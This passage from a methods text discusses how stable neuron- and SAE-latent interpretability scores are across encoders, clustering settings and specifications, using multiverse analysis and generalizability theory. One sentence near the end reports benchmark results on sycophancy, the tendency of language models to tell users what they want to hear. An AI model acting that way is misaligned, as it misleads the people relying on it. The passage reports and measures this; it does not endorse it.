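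Gupta and Kumar found the weak correlation of 0.21 discussed earlier when they recomputed D with what they call a different CLIP text head. They conclude that semantic distinctness is relative to the language model's "conceptual ontology", but there are at least three other possible explanations.

First, Gupta and Kumar don't name the second text head or say whether they changed the image encoder with it. If they kept the original image encoder but took the text head from another CLIP model, the second set of scores would be mostly noise. If they changed both, the correlation also reflects the change in image embeddings.

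Second, D measures very small differences. In a steering experiment, Pach and colleagues found that CLIP similarity averaged 0.283 between images and their correct class names and 0.185 between images and random class names, with a standard deviation of 0.028 for the random pairs. If similarities between a PSI prototype and the wrong prompts vary about as much, the gap between the best two would average 0.28 standard deviations, or about 0.008, by chance alone. A change of 0.01 in one similarity could then double the gap or put another prompt on top.

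We can also calculate how much noise a correlation of 0.21 implies. Suppose that each encoder's D is the sum of a shared part with variance τ² and an independent part with variance ν². The correlation is

$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\nu^2},$$

and for normal scores a Spearman correlation of 0.21 corresponds to 0.22 here. This gives ν ≈ 1.9τ, so the part specific to each encoder varies almost twice as much as the part they share. If both runs used the same patches, the shared part even includes some noise, because an unusual set of patches would affect both scores.

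The third possible cause is that D as written ranks prompts rather than concepts, as noted earlier, and each of the 267 concepts appears in six phrasings, or templates. Suppose a cluster's best matches are "a photo of a dog" at 0.290, "a picture of a dog" at 0.287 and "a photo of a wolf" at 0.262. Ranking prompts gives a gap of 0.003, while ranking concepts by their best phrasing gives 0.028. The more clearly a cluster matches one concept, the more likely two phrasings of that concept are to take the top two places. D then measures how the text encoder responds to "photo" and "picture", which may differ between encoders.

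The simplest solution is to average the six text vectors of each concept, scale the average to length one, and rank the 267 concepts.

Merging the templates doesn't remove related concepts. Tiny-ImageNet's classes include golden retrievers, Labrador retrievers and several other dog breeds, so a cluster of dog faces has many close matches. This may be why channel 1721, the dog-face channel, had a low D. If the list had contained "dog" but no breeds, the same cluster might have had a wide gap.

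To separate these causes, the analyst should first test D with a single text encoder. One test computes D from three of the six templates and again from the other three. Another uses two random halves of the concept list. If D correlates at only 0.3 between the halves, the second text encoder isn't the main problem. If the correlations within encoders A and B are $r_{AA}$ and $r_{BB}$, the correlation between the encoders without this noise would be about

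$$\frac{r_{AB}}{\sqrt{r_{AA}\,r_{BB}}}.$$

If the correlation within each encoder were 0.4, for example, an observed correlation of 0.21 between encoders would correspond to about 0.53 after correcting for noise. The encoders would then agree moderately about which clusters are easy to name, but the noise in D would obscure that agreement.

How much this matters for PSI depends on the other two components, Ŝ and Q̂. Raising D from chance to its maximum increases D̂ from 0.5 to 1, which doubles PSI. If nearly all channels in a layer have high Ŝ and Q̂, their ranking would depend mostly on D.

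### Anisotropy and the level of a score

Many encoders produce vectors that point in a narrow range of directions, so even unrelated inputs get similar vectors. This is called anisotropy. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* measured it as the mean cosine similarity between pairs of natural images. The mean was 0.52 for CLIP ViT-B/32 (PSI's default encoder), 0.33 for BLIP2 (another image-and-text model) and 0.07 for DINOv3 (the successor to DINOv2). MS was also highest with CLIP and lowest with DINOv3.

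A simple model explains the effect. Suppose every embedding consists of one common direction, which accounts for a share q of its squared length, and a remainder that varies between images. If two remainders have a cosine similarity of r, the full embeddings have a similarity of

$$s=q+(1-q)\,r.$$

With q = 0.52, two images have a similarity of 0.52 if their remainders are unrelated, and 0.76 if their remainders have a similarity of 0.5. MS is a weighted average of such similarities, so it rises in the same way.

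PSI's S, by contrast, doesn't change under this model if the silhouette uses cosine distance. The cosine distance is (1 − q)(1 − r), so the common direction shrinks all distances by the same factor, which cancels because the silhouette is a ratio of distances.

The SemanticLens score changes in a less convenient way because it compares sums of embeddings. For two clusters of 15 images whose remainders are unrelated across clusters, the score without a common direction is 1, however similar the images are within each cluster. With q = 0.5, the score is 0.35 if the remainders within each cluster have a similarity of 0.5, and 0.48 if they have a similarity of 0.9. Anisotropy therefore lowers the score and makes it depend on how similar the images are within each cluster.

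### Which corrections can change the ranking

To correct MS, the analyst can subtract the mean similarity m of random pairs, or also rescale the result so that 1 remains the maximum:

$$\mathrm{MS}'=\frac{\mathrm{MS}-m}{1-m}.$$

Both versions treat all units alike, so they make score levels more comparable between encoders but can't change the ranking of units. Anisotropy of this simple kind therefore can't explain a low rank correlation between two encoders.

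Centring subtracts the mean embedding from every embedding before computing similarities. It can change the ranking if the common direction is stronger in some images than in others. Suppose this direction accounts for 80% of the squared length in one half of the dataset and 40% in the other, and the remainders average out to zero. If the remainders of two images from the first half have a similarity of 0.2, the images' full similarity is 0.84. If the remainders of two images from the second half have a similarity of 0.7, the full similarity is 0.82. After centring, the similarities are 0.26 and 0.71, so a unit that responds to the first pair now ranks below a unit that responds to the second.

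Whitening goes further. After centring, it rescales the embeddings so that they vary equally in every direction:

$$z=\Sigma^{-1/2}(x-\bar{x}),$$

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the embeddings. This removes dominant directions, but it also amplifies directions that contained little except noise.

The analyst has to estimate the covariance Σ from a large set of images, not from one unit's examples. Fifty embeddings in 512 dimensions span only 49 dimensions around their mean, so whitening them with their own covariance puts every pair at the same distance and makes the silhouette zero for every unit.

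| Correction | Effect on the level of MS | Can it change the ranking of units? |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract the random-pair mean | Moves the baseline to zero | No |
| Subtract it and rescale | Moves the baseline to zero and keeps the maximum at 1 | No |
| Centre the embeddings | Brings the baseline close to zero | Yes |
| Whiten the embeddings | Brings the baseline close to zero | Yes, often more than centring |

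Centring and whitening create new specifications of the score, so the stability test should include them, along with the rank correlation between corrected and uncorrected scores from the same encoder.

Scores that compare images with text need a separate mean for each kind of vector, probably because images and texts lie in different regions of the embedding space. Pach and colleagues report a similarity of about 0.48 for random pairs of images in CLIP, but only 0.185 for random pairs of an image and a class name.

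### MS with two image encoders

Pach and colleagues computed MS with both DINOv2 and CLIP ViT-B. For the raw neurons in the last layer of the larger CLIP model they studied, the average is 0.0135 with DINOv2 and 0.48 with CLIP ViT-B, which is about the level that anisotropy alone would produce. The table shows the averages for Matryoshka SAEs on the same layer, before and after the rescaling above, using the raw neurons' average as m.

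| SAE width relative to the layer | DINOv2 | CLIP | DINOv2, rescaled | CLIP, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.59 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.23 | 0.62 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 0.22 | 0.61 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| 16 | 0.19 | 0.59 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| 64 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 0.12 | 0.11 |

The choice of encoder makes little difference to this comparison between groups. The rescaling removes most of the difference in level between the two encoders' scores, and both encoders give the highest average at four times the original width and the lowest at 64 times.

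Ratios between scores are much less stable. At four times the width, the SAE's average score is about 17 times that of the raw neurons with DINOv2, but only 1.3 times with CLIP. Pach and colleagues describe the SAE's advantage as less distinct with CLIP, but the latents' scores also vary less there. The advantage is 1.1 standard deviations of the latents' scores with DINOv2 and 1.3 with CLIP.

None of this shows whether the encoders rank the latents in the same order. Pach and colleagues plot each encoder's scores from highest to lowest and call the results consistent, but they sort the scores separately for each encoder. Two encoders could produce identical curves even if entirely different latents scored highest under each.

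The study's benchmark would allow a direct test, because it lists both encoders' scores for every unit in 1,000 pairs. But the correlation between those scores would probably be higher than for an ordinary SAE. Pach and colleagues chose the pairs to cover small and large differences evenly, so the scores are more spread out than in a random sample.

### Comparing MS with human judgements

A user study with 71 people used the same pairs. Participants saw the 16 most activating images for each unit in a pair and chose the set that looked "more similar and focused on the same thing". Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided.

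The majority agreed with MS in 79.0% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. Agreement rose from 55.7% for pairs whose scores differed by less than 0.1 to 93.5% for those whose scores differed by 0.8 to 0.9. An appendix table gives 100% for this last group.

The 79.0% is calculated as if all differences up to 0.9 were equally common, but in a real SAE most differences are small. In the Matryoshka SAE at four times the width, the scores have a standard deviation of 0.19. If they were normally distributed, 29% of random pairs would differ by less than 0.1 and more than half by less than 0.2. Applying the agreement rates in the appendix to this distribution gives an overall agreement of about 69%.

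The two encoders performed about equally well in the study. Weighted by the number of pairs in each group, agreement is about 81% with DINOv2 and 81 to 82% with CLIP. The encoders still may not be interchangeable, since they may be wrong about different pairs.

To learn which encoder agrees better with people, the analyst should look only at the pairs that the encoders order differently. If they disagree on 100 of 1,000 pairs, a 55–45 split in favour of one encoder could easily be chance. A split of about 60–40 would be reasonable evidence, even though the overall agreement rates would differ by only two percentage points.

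The study also tests a narrower property than monosemanticity. People saw only the 16 images that activated a unit most strongly, while MS uses the whole dataset, so their judgements provide no evidence about whether the unit also responds moderately to a second concept. People might also rank a unit for wooden objects below a unit for photographs with the same composition, because the images of wooden objects look less alike.

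### Replacing the encoder with the SAE's own latents

The Tversky score, TMS, avoids a separate encoder by asking whether the images that activate a latent also activate the same other latents. For each image i, let $B_i$ be the set of active latents. A latent counts as active if its activation is above its mean on the training data. The similarity of two images is

$$\frac{|B_i\cap B_j|}{|B_i\cap B_j|+\alpha|B_i\setminus B_j|+\beta|B_j\setminus B_i|},$$

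and TMS is the average over sampled pairs of images that activate the latent being scored. With α = β = 1, the default, this is the Jaccard index. If one image activates latents a, b, c and d and another activates a, b and e, they share two of five latents, and the similarity is 0.4. With α = β = 0.5, it would be 0.57.

*Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* compares TMS with MS for 54 SAEs, 18 on each of three base models. The Spearman correlations between the latents' scores range from 0.22 to 0.93.

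| Base model | Lowest correlation | Highest correlation |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 0.50 | 0.93 |
| BLIP2 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| CLIP | 0.22 | 0.90 |

The correlation varied from 0.22 to 0.90 across the 18 CLIP SAEs, depending mainly on the number of active latents. For one type of SAE, it was between 0.22 and 0.35 with a target of 10 active latents per image and between 0.87 and 0.90 with a target of 64. The study attributes the lower agreement for CLIP to anisotropy, but the encoder's anisotropy was the same for all 18 SAEs despite this variation.

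The SAEs with 10 active latents were also worse. A simple classifier identified the image's class from their latents only 56 to 71% of the time, compared with about 88% for SAEs with 64 active latents. Poor SAEs may therefore explain more of the disagreement than anisotropy does.

Even the high correlations don't confirm TMS independently, because MS in this comparison is computed with the same base model on which the SAE was trained. The SAE computes its latents from that model's embeddings, so images with similar embeddings tend to activate similar latents, which produces some of the agreement between the two scores.

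TMS also retains several choices that a stability test should vary:

- The threshold for calling a latent active. A higher threshold leaves fewer latents in each set and fewer images to compare.
- The values of α and β, and the number of sampled pairs.
- The SAE itself. The other latents act as the measuring instrument, so retraining the SAE can change a latent's score even if that latent recurs exactly.

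The number of active latents per image sets a minimum for TMS. Two images that activate a latent always share at least that latent, so if K latents are active in each image, TMS can't fall below 1 / (2K − 1), which is 0.053 for K = 10 but only 0.008 for K = 64. The study finds higher TMS in one type of SAE at K = 10, and part of this difference may come from the higher minimum. Leaving the scored latent out of both sets would remove this minimum.

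A latent can have a low TMS even if it represents a single concept. For example, a latent for the colour red may be active on cars, flowers and clothes, which have few other latents in common. A latent that combines two concepts can also score well if they usually occur together.

One experiment gives TMS some practical support. The researchers removed the latents most useful for recognising a class and measured the loss of accuracy. Across the 18 CLIP SAEs, the loss from removing four latents correlated at 0.86 with mean TMS and at 0.65 with mean MS. With only 18 SAEs, the 95% intervals are wide, at about 0.67 to 0.95 and 0.27 to 0.86. When 16 or more latents were removed, neither score correlated significantly with the loss. For DINOv3, MS was the better predictor at every number of latents tested. The number of active latents may also affect both TMS and the loss.

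Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, propose another measure without an encoder, but it needs concept labels. They estimate the distribution of a unit's activation for each of k concepts and calculate how distinct the k distributions are:

$$\sqrt{\frac{H(\text{mixture})-\frac1k\sum_i H(\text{concept } i)}{\log_2 k}}.$$

H is entropy in bits, and the mixture gives every concept equal weight. The result is 0 if all distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

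This score depends on the labels instead of the encoder. For the same SAE with about 16,000 latents on the language model Gemma-2-2B, the average score is 0.431 on a dataset with six emotions and 0.650 on one with four news topics. The score also measures a different property from PSI and MS. A unit that responds weakly to sport, moderately to business and strongly to science can score close to 1, although many people would call it polysemantic. Fereidouni and colleagues accept this because they consider distinct activation levels compatible with monosemanticity. A disagreement with PSI or MS would therefore not show that an encoder is at fault.

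### Sentence encoders

The same questions apply to scores for language models, but text encoders have more settings. The ablations in the published version of *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* vary the number of clusters and the language models, but not the sentence encoder.

The test that needs the least compute re-embeds the saved descriptions with a second encoder. PRISM's main experiments cover about 60 units per model, so this means embedding about 300 short texts. It tests only the last step of the score. A full rerun also re-embeds the excerpts, forms new clusters and prompts the language model for new descriptions. The original procedure takes about nine minutes per unit, or nine hours for 60 units, but reusing saved excerpts would shorten the rerun.

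A full rerun needs a control in which the analyst repeats the descriptions once with the original encoder and clusters, because the language model may describe even the same clusters differently. With only 60 units, the results will still be imprecise. For example, an observed correlation of 0.5 between encoders has a 95% interval from about 0.28 to 0.67.

Three settings deserve attention besides the choice of encoder:

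- **Instruction prefix.** Some encoders accept a sentence that states the task, such as finding texts on the same topic. A different instruction can change which texts count as similar, and an identical prefix on short descriptions may make them all more alike. The prefix belongs in the specification, even if it is empty.
- **Pooling.** A language model produces a vector for every token, meaning every word or piece of a word, and pooling turns these into one vector. Some encoders take the average and others the vector of the last token. In a long excerpt, an average may mostly reflect the general topic, while the unit responded to a single word.
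- **Truncation.** Encoders have a maximum input length. PRISM's excerpts are 512 tokens long. An encoder that reads only the first 256 would miss the activating word in about half of them, if such words are spread evenly through the text.

Pooling and truncation can make a monosemantic unit look polysemantic. Suppose a unit responds only to the word "however". Its excerpts may cover law, sport and cooking, and their embeddings will probably cluster by topic. PRISM partly compensates for this by highlighting the activating words for the language model that writes the descriptions. But according to the paper, the language model tends to mention context that a human annotator left out, so the descriptions can still include topics, which makes them less similar. A useful variation is to embed only a short window around the activating word, which also solves the truncation problem.

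Anisotropy affects descriptions too, so a similarity of 0.6 can be high for one sentence encoder and ordinary for another. As a baseline, *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* embeds five random descriptions from other units. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the real scores are often close to this baseline. An analyst needs a new baseline for each encoder before comparing score levels, and the random descriptions should come from the same language model and prompt as the real ones so that the styles match.

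### Choosing encoders for a test

The encoders in a stability test should differ in their training data and training method. Two versions of CLIP may share blind spots, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between CLIP and DINOv2, which was trained on images without captions. Disagreement between similar encoders is more informative because they ought to agree. If PSI's second text encoder was correctly paired, the correlation of 0.21 came from two models of the same family.

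An analyst should avoid using the model under study as the encoder. If the model represents cellphones and rulers in nearly the same direction, a unit that responds to both will look monosemantic when the analyst uses that model to measure their similarity. The comparison of TMS with MS has this weakness. Scoring a large CLIP model with a smaller one, as Pach and colleagues do in their appendix, reduces the problem but may not remove it, because the two models have similar training. PRISM also uses GPT-2 XL to embed descriptions of GPT-2 XL's neurons, but only to draw a map of the descriptions, not to compute the score.

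The encoder also has to work on the kind of input the score uses. Good performance on whole photographs doesn't guarantee good performance on small, enlarged crops. A quick way to check this is to count, using crops with known content, how often two crops of the same concept are more similar than two crops of different concepts. An encoder that fails this check shouldn't be part of the test, since its disagreement with the others wouldn't be evidence about the score.

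Finally, the encoder should agree with human judgements, especially on close pairs, which are the hardest to rank correctly. The MS study has enough data to check this, while PRISM's comparison covers only six units and one annotator, a co-author. If several encoders pass these checks but still rank the units differently, the analyst should report all of them rather than pick the one with the most appealing results, and can consider averaging their rankings.

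## Varying all the choices together

Changing one setting at a time while the others stay at their defaults misses interactions, where the effect of one choice depends on another. For example, a unit may respond to both photographs and drawings of dogs and cars. Encoder A ignores the style of an image, so its embeddings form two groups and k = 2 fits them well. Encoder B also separates photographs from drawings, so its embeddings form four groups, and with k = 2 the clusters may reflect style instead of object. An analyst who chooses k = 2 with encoder A and keeps it for encoder B never tests encoder B with k = 4, which suits it better.

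Interactions can also reverse a claim about groups. In an invented example, layer4's mean score exceeds layer3's by 0.10 with the default settings, encoder A and k = 2. Switching only the encoder to B lowers the difference to 0.07, and switching only k to 4 lowers it to 0.09. If the two effects added up, making both changes would leave a difference of 0.06. Instead, the difference is −0.03, so layer3 scores higher, even though layer4 still scored higher after each change alone.

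Gupta and Kumar varied the number of patches and the text encoder separately, and they compared the layers only under the default settings. This design can miss interactions between the choices, which are common enough elsewhere in machine learning to be a concern. *Modeling the Machine Learning Multiverse* (2022) examined why networks trained on large batches of examples often do worse on new data, and found that the effect of batch size depends on the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step.

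### Choosing the specifications

A crossed design combines every option for one choice with every option for the others. Steegen and colleagues introduced this approach to psychology as multiverse analysis in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis* (2016). They reanalysed a study that reported that fertility affects religiosity differently in single women and women in relationships (p = 0.012). Five data-processing steps were open to choice, such as which days of the cycle count as fertile. They dropped 60 of the 180 combinations as inconsistent, and only 7 of the remaining 120 gave a p-value below 0.05.

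A modest crossed design for PSI could use these options:

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Number of patches, n | 50; 100 |
| Patches per image | Any number; at most one |
| Image encoder | Three |
| Text encoder | Three, each trained with one of the image encoders |
| Clustering | K-means with k from 2 to 5; k-means with k from 2 to 10; hierarchical with k from 2 to 5 |

There are 108 combinations, but 72 of them pair an image encoder with the wrong text encoder, which leaves 36 valid specifications. Changing one setting at a time, counting the image and text encoders as one setting, would cover only seven of these.

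*Specification Curve* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2015) includes only specifications that fit the theory, are statistically valid and don't duplicate one another. For example, k-means with straight-line distance nearly duplicates k-means with cosine distance, so only one belongs in the set. An option that is clearly worse than another doesn't belong either. Using 20 null draws has no advantage over 1,000 except speed, so every specification can use 1,000.

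The analyst should make these exclusions before computing any scores, because afterwards it is too easy to find reasons to exclude specifications that gave unwelcome results. Simonsohn and colleagues suggest registering the whole set of specifications in advance. They accept that experts will disagree about which specifications are reasonable, but a published list at least lets readers see where they disagree.

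If there are too many specifications to run, the analyst can draw a random subset and use the same subset for every unit. The analyst can also separate a small main test from a larger exploratory one. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) studied how the software around a language model affects its scores on safety benchmarks. Its analysis plan listed 29 open choices. The main test varied three, giving 18 specifications, and the exploratory test varied nine, giving 384.

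Many specifications can also share computation. In the PSI design, each image encoder has to embed a patch only once, because all three clustering methods can use the saved vectors. The 50 strongest patches are among the 100 strongest, so the smaller n requires no new embeddings.

The analyst should keep every result, including failed runs. For example, a density-based algorithm may return a single cluster, for which the silhouette is undefined. Dropping such units would remove many of the units most likely to be monosemantic, so the plan should specify their score.

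### Reading a specification curve

A specification curve shows the results of all specifications, sorted by size. In the version by Simonsohn and colleagues, the upper panel plots the sorted estimates and the lower panel marks which options produced each one. The table below does the same for the invented layer comparison, with the number of patches per image as a third choice.

| Layer4 minus layer3 | Encoder | k | Patches per image |
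|---|---|---|---|
| −0.05 | B | 4 | At most one |
| −0.03 | B | 4 | Any number |
| 0.05 | B | 2 | At most one |
| 0.06 | A | 4 | At most one |
| 0.07 | B | 2 | Any number |
| 0.08 | A | 2 | At most one |
| 0.09 | A | 4 | Any number |
| 0.10 | A | 2 | Any number |

Later layers score higher in six of the eight specifications. Both exceptions combine encoder B with k = 4. Limiting the patches per image lowers the difference by 0.02 or 0.03 but never changes its sign. The default, in the last row, gives the largest difference, so a paper that reported only the default would overstate the effect even if the sign were right.

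Six out of eight can't be read as a 75% probability that the claim is true, because adding a third encoder that behaves just like A would raise the count to ten out of twelve without adding real evidence. The two exceptions may even be the better measurements, if encoder B really does form four groups. The analyst has to look at the clusters to settle this, and until then should state the settings under which the claim holds.

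Even complete agreement about the sign of an effect can be weak evidence, because all specifications use the same data. Simonsohn and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which employers received fictitious job applications, some with distinctively Black names. Applicants with those names got fewer calls back in all 90 specifications. They then shuffled the names at random 500 times and recomputed all 90 results each time. In the shuffled data, all 90 results had the same sign often enough to give a p-value of 0.125. The median effect was stronger evidence, because one that large was very unlikely in the shuffled data (p < 0.002).

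To compare layers, the analyst can shuffle the layer labels among the channels, keeping each channel's scores from all specifications together. But with thousands of channels, even a tiny difference between layers will be statistically significant, so the size of the difference and the settings that change it are more informative than the p-value.

A single curve with hundreds of specifications is hard to read. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) split 960 combinations from a study that used machine learning into six curves, by type of algorithm and statistical test.

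### Dividing the variance among the choices

Claims about individual units need a different summary, because there are thousands of units and each has a score under every specification. Generalizability theory, which comes from educational testing, extends the ICC's division of variance to several choices at once. For unit u, encoder e and clustering method c, the score is

$$x_{uec}=\mu+\alpha_u+\beta_e+\gamma_c+(\beta\gamma)_{ec}+(\alpha\beta)_{ue}+(\alpha\gamma)_{uc}+\varepsilon_{uec}.$$

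The term $\alpha_u$ is the unit's own level. The terms $\beta_e$, $\gamma_c$ and $(\beta\gamma)_{ec}$ shift all units equally, so they don't affect the ranking. The unit-by-encoder term $(\alpha\beta)_{ue}$ is the part of a score specific to one unit paired with one encoder. The unit-by-clustering term $(\alpha\gamma)_{uc}$ is the equivalent for clustering settings, and would capture cases like neuron 1177 from Dreyer and colleagues, for which two clusters are apparently too few. Everything else, including seed noise, goes into the residual $\varepsilon_{uec}$.

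The components are easy to estimate if every unit has one score for each combination of $n_E$ encoders and $n_C$ clustering methods. An analysis of variance gives a mean square M for units, for each interaction with units, and for the residual. Then

$$\sigma^2_{uE}\approx\frac{M_{uE}-M_\varepsilon}{n_C},\qquad \sigma^2_{uC}\approx\frac{M_{uC}-M_\varepsilon}{n_E},\qquad \sigma^2_u\approx\frac{M_u-M_{uE}-M_{uC}+M_\varepsilon}{n_E\,n_C}.$$

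As an invented example, take three encoders and two clustering methods, with mean squares of 4.04 for units, 0.68 for unit by encoder, 0.44 for unit by clustering and 0.08 for the residual. The components are

- 0.50 for units,
- 0.30 for unit by encoder,
- 0.12 for unit by clustering,
- 0.08 for the residual.

These formulas need a complete grid of specifications, but a mixed-effects model can estimate the same components from a random subset. *GeneralizIT* (2024) describes a Python package that does the standard calculations.

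The generalizability coefficient, G, is the share of variance that belongs to the units when the analyst averages each unit's score over $n_E$ encoders, $n_C$ clustering methods and $n_S$ seeds per combination:

$$G=\frac{\sigma^2_u}{\sigma^2_u+\dfrac{\sigma^2_{uE}}{n_E}+\dfrac{\sigma^2_{uC}}{n_C}+\dfrac{\sigma^2_\varepsilon}{n_E\,n_C\,n_S}}.$$

*The Dice Roll Method* (2026) uses a coefficient of the same form to decide whether an audit of language models needs more repeated queries or more models. For the example, the formula gives:

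| Encoders | Clustering methods | Seeds | Runs per unit | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1 | 100 | 100 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 2 | 5 | 30 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 5 | 1 | 30 | 0.87 |

Running a hundred seeds barely raises G because extra seeds reduce only the residual variance. With a single encoder, G can't exceed 0.50 / 0.80 = 0.63, however many clustering methods and seeds the analyst adds. Thirty runs raise G much more when they cover six encoders and five clustering methods than when they repeat each of six encoder and clustering combinations five times.

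The formula assumes that the whole residual is seed noise, but some of it may come from units whose scores are unusual under one combination of encoder and clustering. More seeds won't reduce that variation, but running at least two per combination separates it from seed noise. The distinction hardly matters in this example, because the design with 30 runs in the fifth row would still have a G of 0.74 if none of the residual were seed noise.

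Like the consistency ICC, G ignores shifts that affect all units equally. For a fixed cutoff, the right measure is the dependability coefficient, Φ, which counts those shifts as error. *A Multi-Faceted Approach to Scrutinizing the Reliability of a Measure* (2017) notes that Φ is generally lower than G for this reason. If the encoders' shifts had a variance of 0.20 in the example, Φ would be 0.42 for a single run and 0.69 for three encoders, two clustering methods and five seeds.

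The variance components also depend on the scale of the score. Suppose a new text encoder lowers PSI's factor D̂ from 0.9 to 0.6 for every channel. PSI then falls by 0.27 for a channel with ŜQ̂ = 0.9, but by only 0.09 for one with ŜQ̂ = 0.3. The analysis of variance counts this difference as a unit-by-encoder effect, even though the ranking is unchanged. On a logarithmic scale, both channels fall by the same amount. Gupta and Kumar often plot log(PSI), which is also the better scale for this analysis when the claims are about rankings.

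### Encoders as a sample or a fixed list

The formula for G assumes that the encoders are a random sample from a larger population, and G measures how well the scores would hold up with other encoders from that population. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) treats human and AI raters of essays as a random sample because they stand for a larger set of possible raters. It treats the two types of writing task as fixed because its conclusions concern those two types.

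If the encoders are a fixed list, the part of a score that depends on them is no longer an error. It belongs to what the analyst wants to measure, and the coefficient becomes

$$G_{\text{fixed}}=\frac{\sigma^2_u+\sigma^2_{uE}/n_E}{\sigma^2_u+\sigma^2_{uE}/n_E+\sigma^2_{uC}/n_C+\sigma^2_\varepsilon/(n_E\,n_C\,n_S)}.$$

This gives 0.80 instead of 0.50 for one encoder, one clustering method and one seed, and 0.91 instead of 0.75 for three encoders, two clustering methods and five seeds. The higher figures support claims such as "this channel ranks high when measured with CLIP ViT-B/32", but a claim that the channel itself is polysemantic should be based on the lower ones.

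Treating encoders as a random sample is always an approximation, because no one has a list of all suitable encoders to draw from. It is most reasonable when the analyst first defines what makes an encoder suitable and then picks several with different training data and methods. Gui (2026), in *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions*, did something similar for automated essay scoring, crossing six text encoders with four scoring methods and applying all 24 systems to two essays from each of 300 candidates. Gui treats these systems as a sample of those that a developer could defend using, and reports a dependability of about 0.76.

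Three versions of CLIP chosen because they were already on the analyst's computer are better described as a fixed list than as a random sample of encoders. Testing thousands of units gives a precise estimate of the unit-by-encoder component for those three encoders, but adding a fourth might change the estimate considerably, and a bootstrap over units wouldn't show this. A simple check is to leave out each encoder in turn and recompute G.

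Estimates of G can be very imprecise. Gringras's main study compared six language models on four benchmarks, with 60,112 scored evaluations, and estimated G at 0.251 with a 95% interval from 0.000 to 0.879. The interval is probably this wide because the study had so few models and benchmarks, which more evaluations per model can't fix.

Reliability can also differ between kinds of units. Gui found that dependability was 0.88 for essays with the most predictable wording and 0.84 for essays with the least predictable wording, which needed more scoring systems to reach the same target. A similar test for an SAE would compute G separately for frequent and rare latents.

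### A joint test of circuit discovery

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, varied many choices together in a related area of interpretability, the study of circuits. Circuits are small sets of connections that researchers identify as responsible for a particular behaviour. One of their tests required GPT-2 small to complete a sentence with a later year than the one in the prompt. They varied how they resampled the data, estimated each connection's importance, averaged these estimates, intervened on the network and pruned the result.

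This produced 125 circuits, and no single method gave consistently similar ones. In a larger set of 330, only 464 of the network's 32,491 possible connections ever appeared. Of these, 231 appeared in at least 10% of the circuits and 94 in at least 30%. Only seven appeared in more than 80% according to the figure caption, or four according to the accompanying table. The methods therefore consistently exclude most connections, but most of the connections they select vary from method to method.

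A second test shows why it is useful to try every combination of choices. Méloux and colleagues compared seven configurations on the language model Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, using the Jaccard index to measure each circuit's overlap with the most typical one. On the same task, one configuration matched the typical circuit exactly. Changing its type of intervention lowered the overlap to 0.57, and then also replacing the sum over examples with the median lowered it to 0.09. The seven configurations don't include the median with the original intervention, so we can't tell whether the median causes such a large drop by itself or only together with the new intervention.

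The circuits with overlaps of 1.00 and 0.09 reproduced the model's behaviour about equally well, with error rates of 0.19 and 0.20, so checking accuracy alone would have missed the disagreement. Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose that a circuit should have a mean Jaccard index of at least 0.8 across at least 100 resamples of the data to be called stable. They also recommend testing other settings and disclosing when a result appears only under some of them.

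### When averaging hides disagreement

Averaging scores over specifications makes sense if the specifications all measure the same property imperfectly, but it is misleading if they measure different properties. A unit that scores 0.9 with one encoder and 0.1 with another has the same average as a unit that scores 0.5 with both, but the average is meaningful only for the second unit.

In circuit discovery, some variation is noise and some reflects real differences between circuits. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found that a better estimation method substantially reduces the variation between samples of the same kind of prompt. But rephrased prompts tend to activate different circuits in the model. Averaging removes the noise between samples, but doing it across phrasings would combine circuits that really are different.

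Averages over units can also hide opposite effects. Gringras used a benchmark of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, to test a program that divides each question among several calls to the same model. The program lowered the safety score of Claude Opus 4.6 by 16.8 percentage points and raised that of Llama 4 by 18.8, so the average change for the two models was only 1 point.

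A neuron-level score warrants caution when a large share of its stable variance depends on the encoder. In the running example, that share is 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.50) = 0.375. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) computes a similar ratio for language models' preferences, where a value near one means the result describes a pairing of model and instrument rather than the model.

The rank correlations between all pairs of specifications show whether the disagreement has a pattern. If the correlations are all moderate and about equal, averaging the scores is reasonable. If the specifications form two blocks, with high correlations within each block and low ones between them, the analyst should report two scores and look at the units on which the blocks disagree.

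*IPMAN* (2026) distinguishes reading a multiverse for its estimates, such as the smallest and largest, from reading it for how the specifications affect those estimates. It argues that the usual plots are poorly suited to the second reading. A table of the choices that change the conclusion is therefore worth including even when there is a specification curve.

### A reporting template

The example entries describe the invented layer comparison.

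| Item | What to report | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The claim, statistic and threshold, fixed in advance | Layer4 has a higher mean score than layer3 in every specification |
| Units | Network, layers, number of units and how the analyst chose them | All channels of layer3 and layer4 in one trained ResNet-50 |
| Options | Every option for each choice, with the default marked | Encoder A* or B; k = 2* or 4; any number* of patches per image or at most one |
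| Exclusions | Invalid, redundant or inferior options, with reasons | Mismatched image and text encoders |
| Runs | Number of specifications and seeds; failed runs and their treatment | 8 specifications, 1 seed each, no failures |
| Result | Default, median, range and number of specifications that support the claim | 0.10; 0.065; −0.05 to 0.10; 6 of 8, so the claim fails |
| Decisive choices | The options or combinations that change the conclusion | Encoder B with k = 4 |
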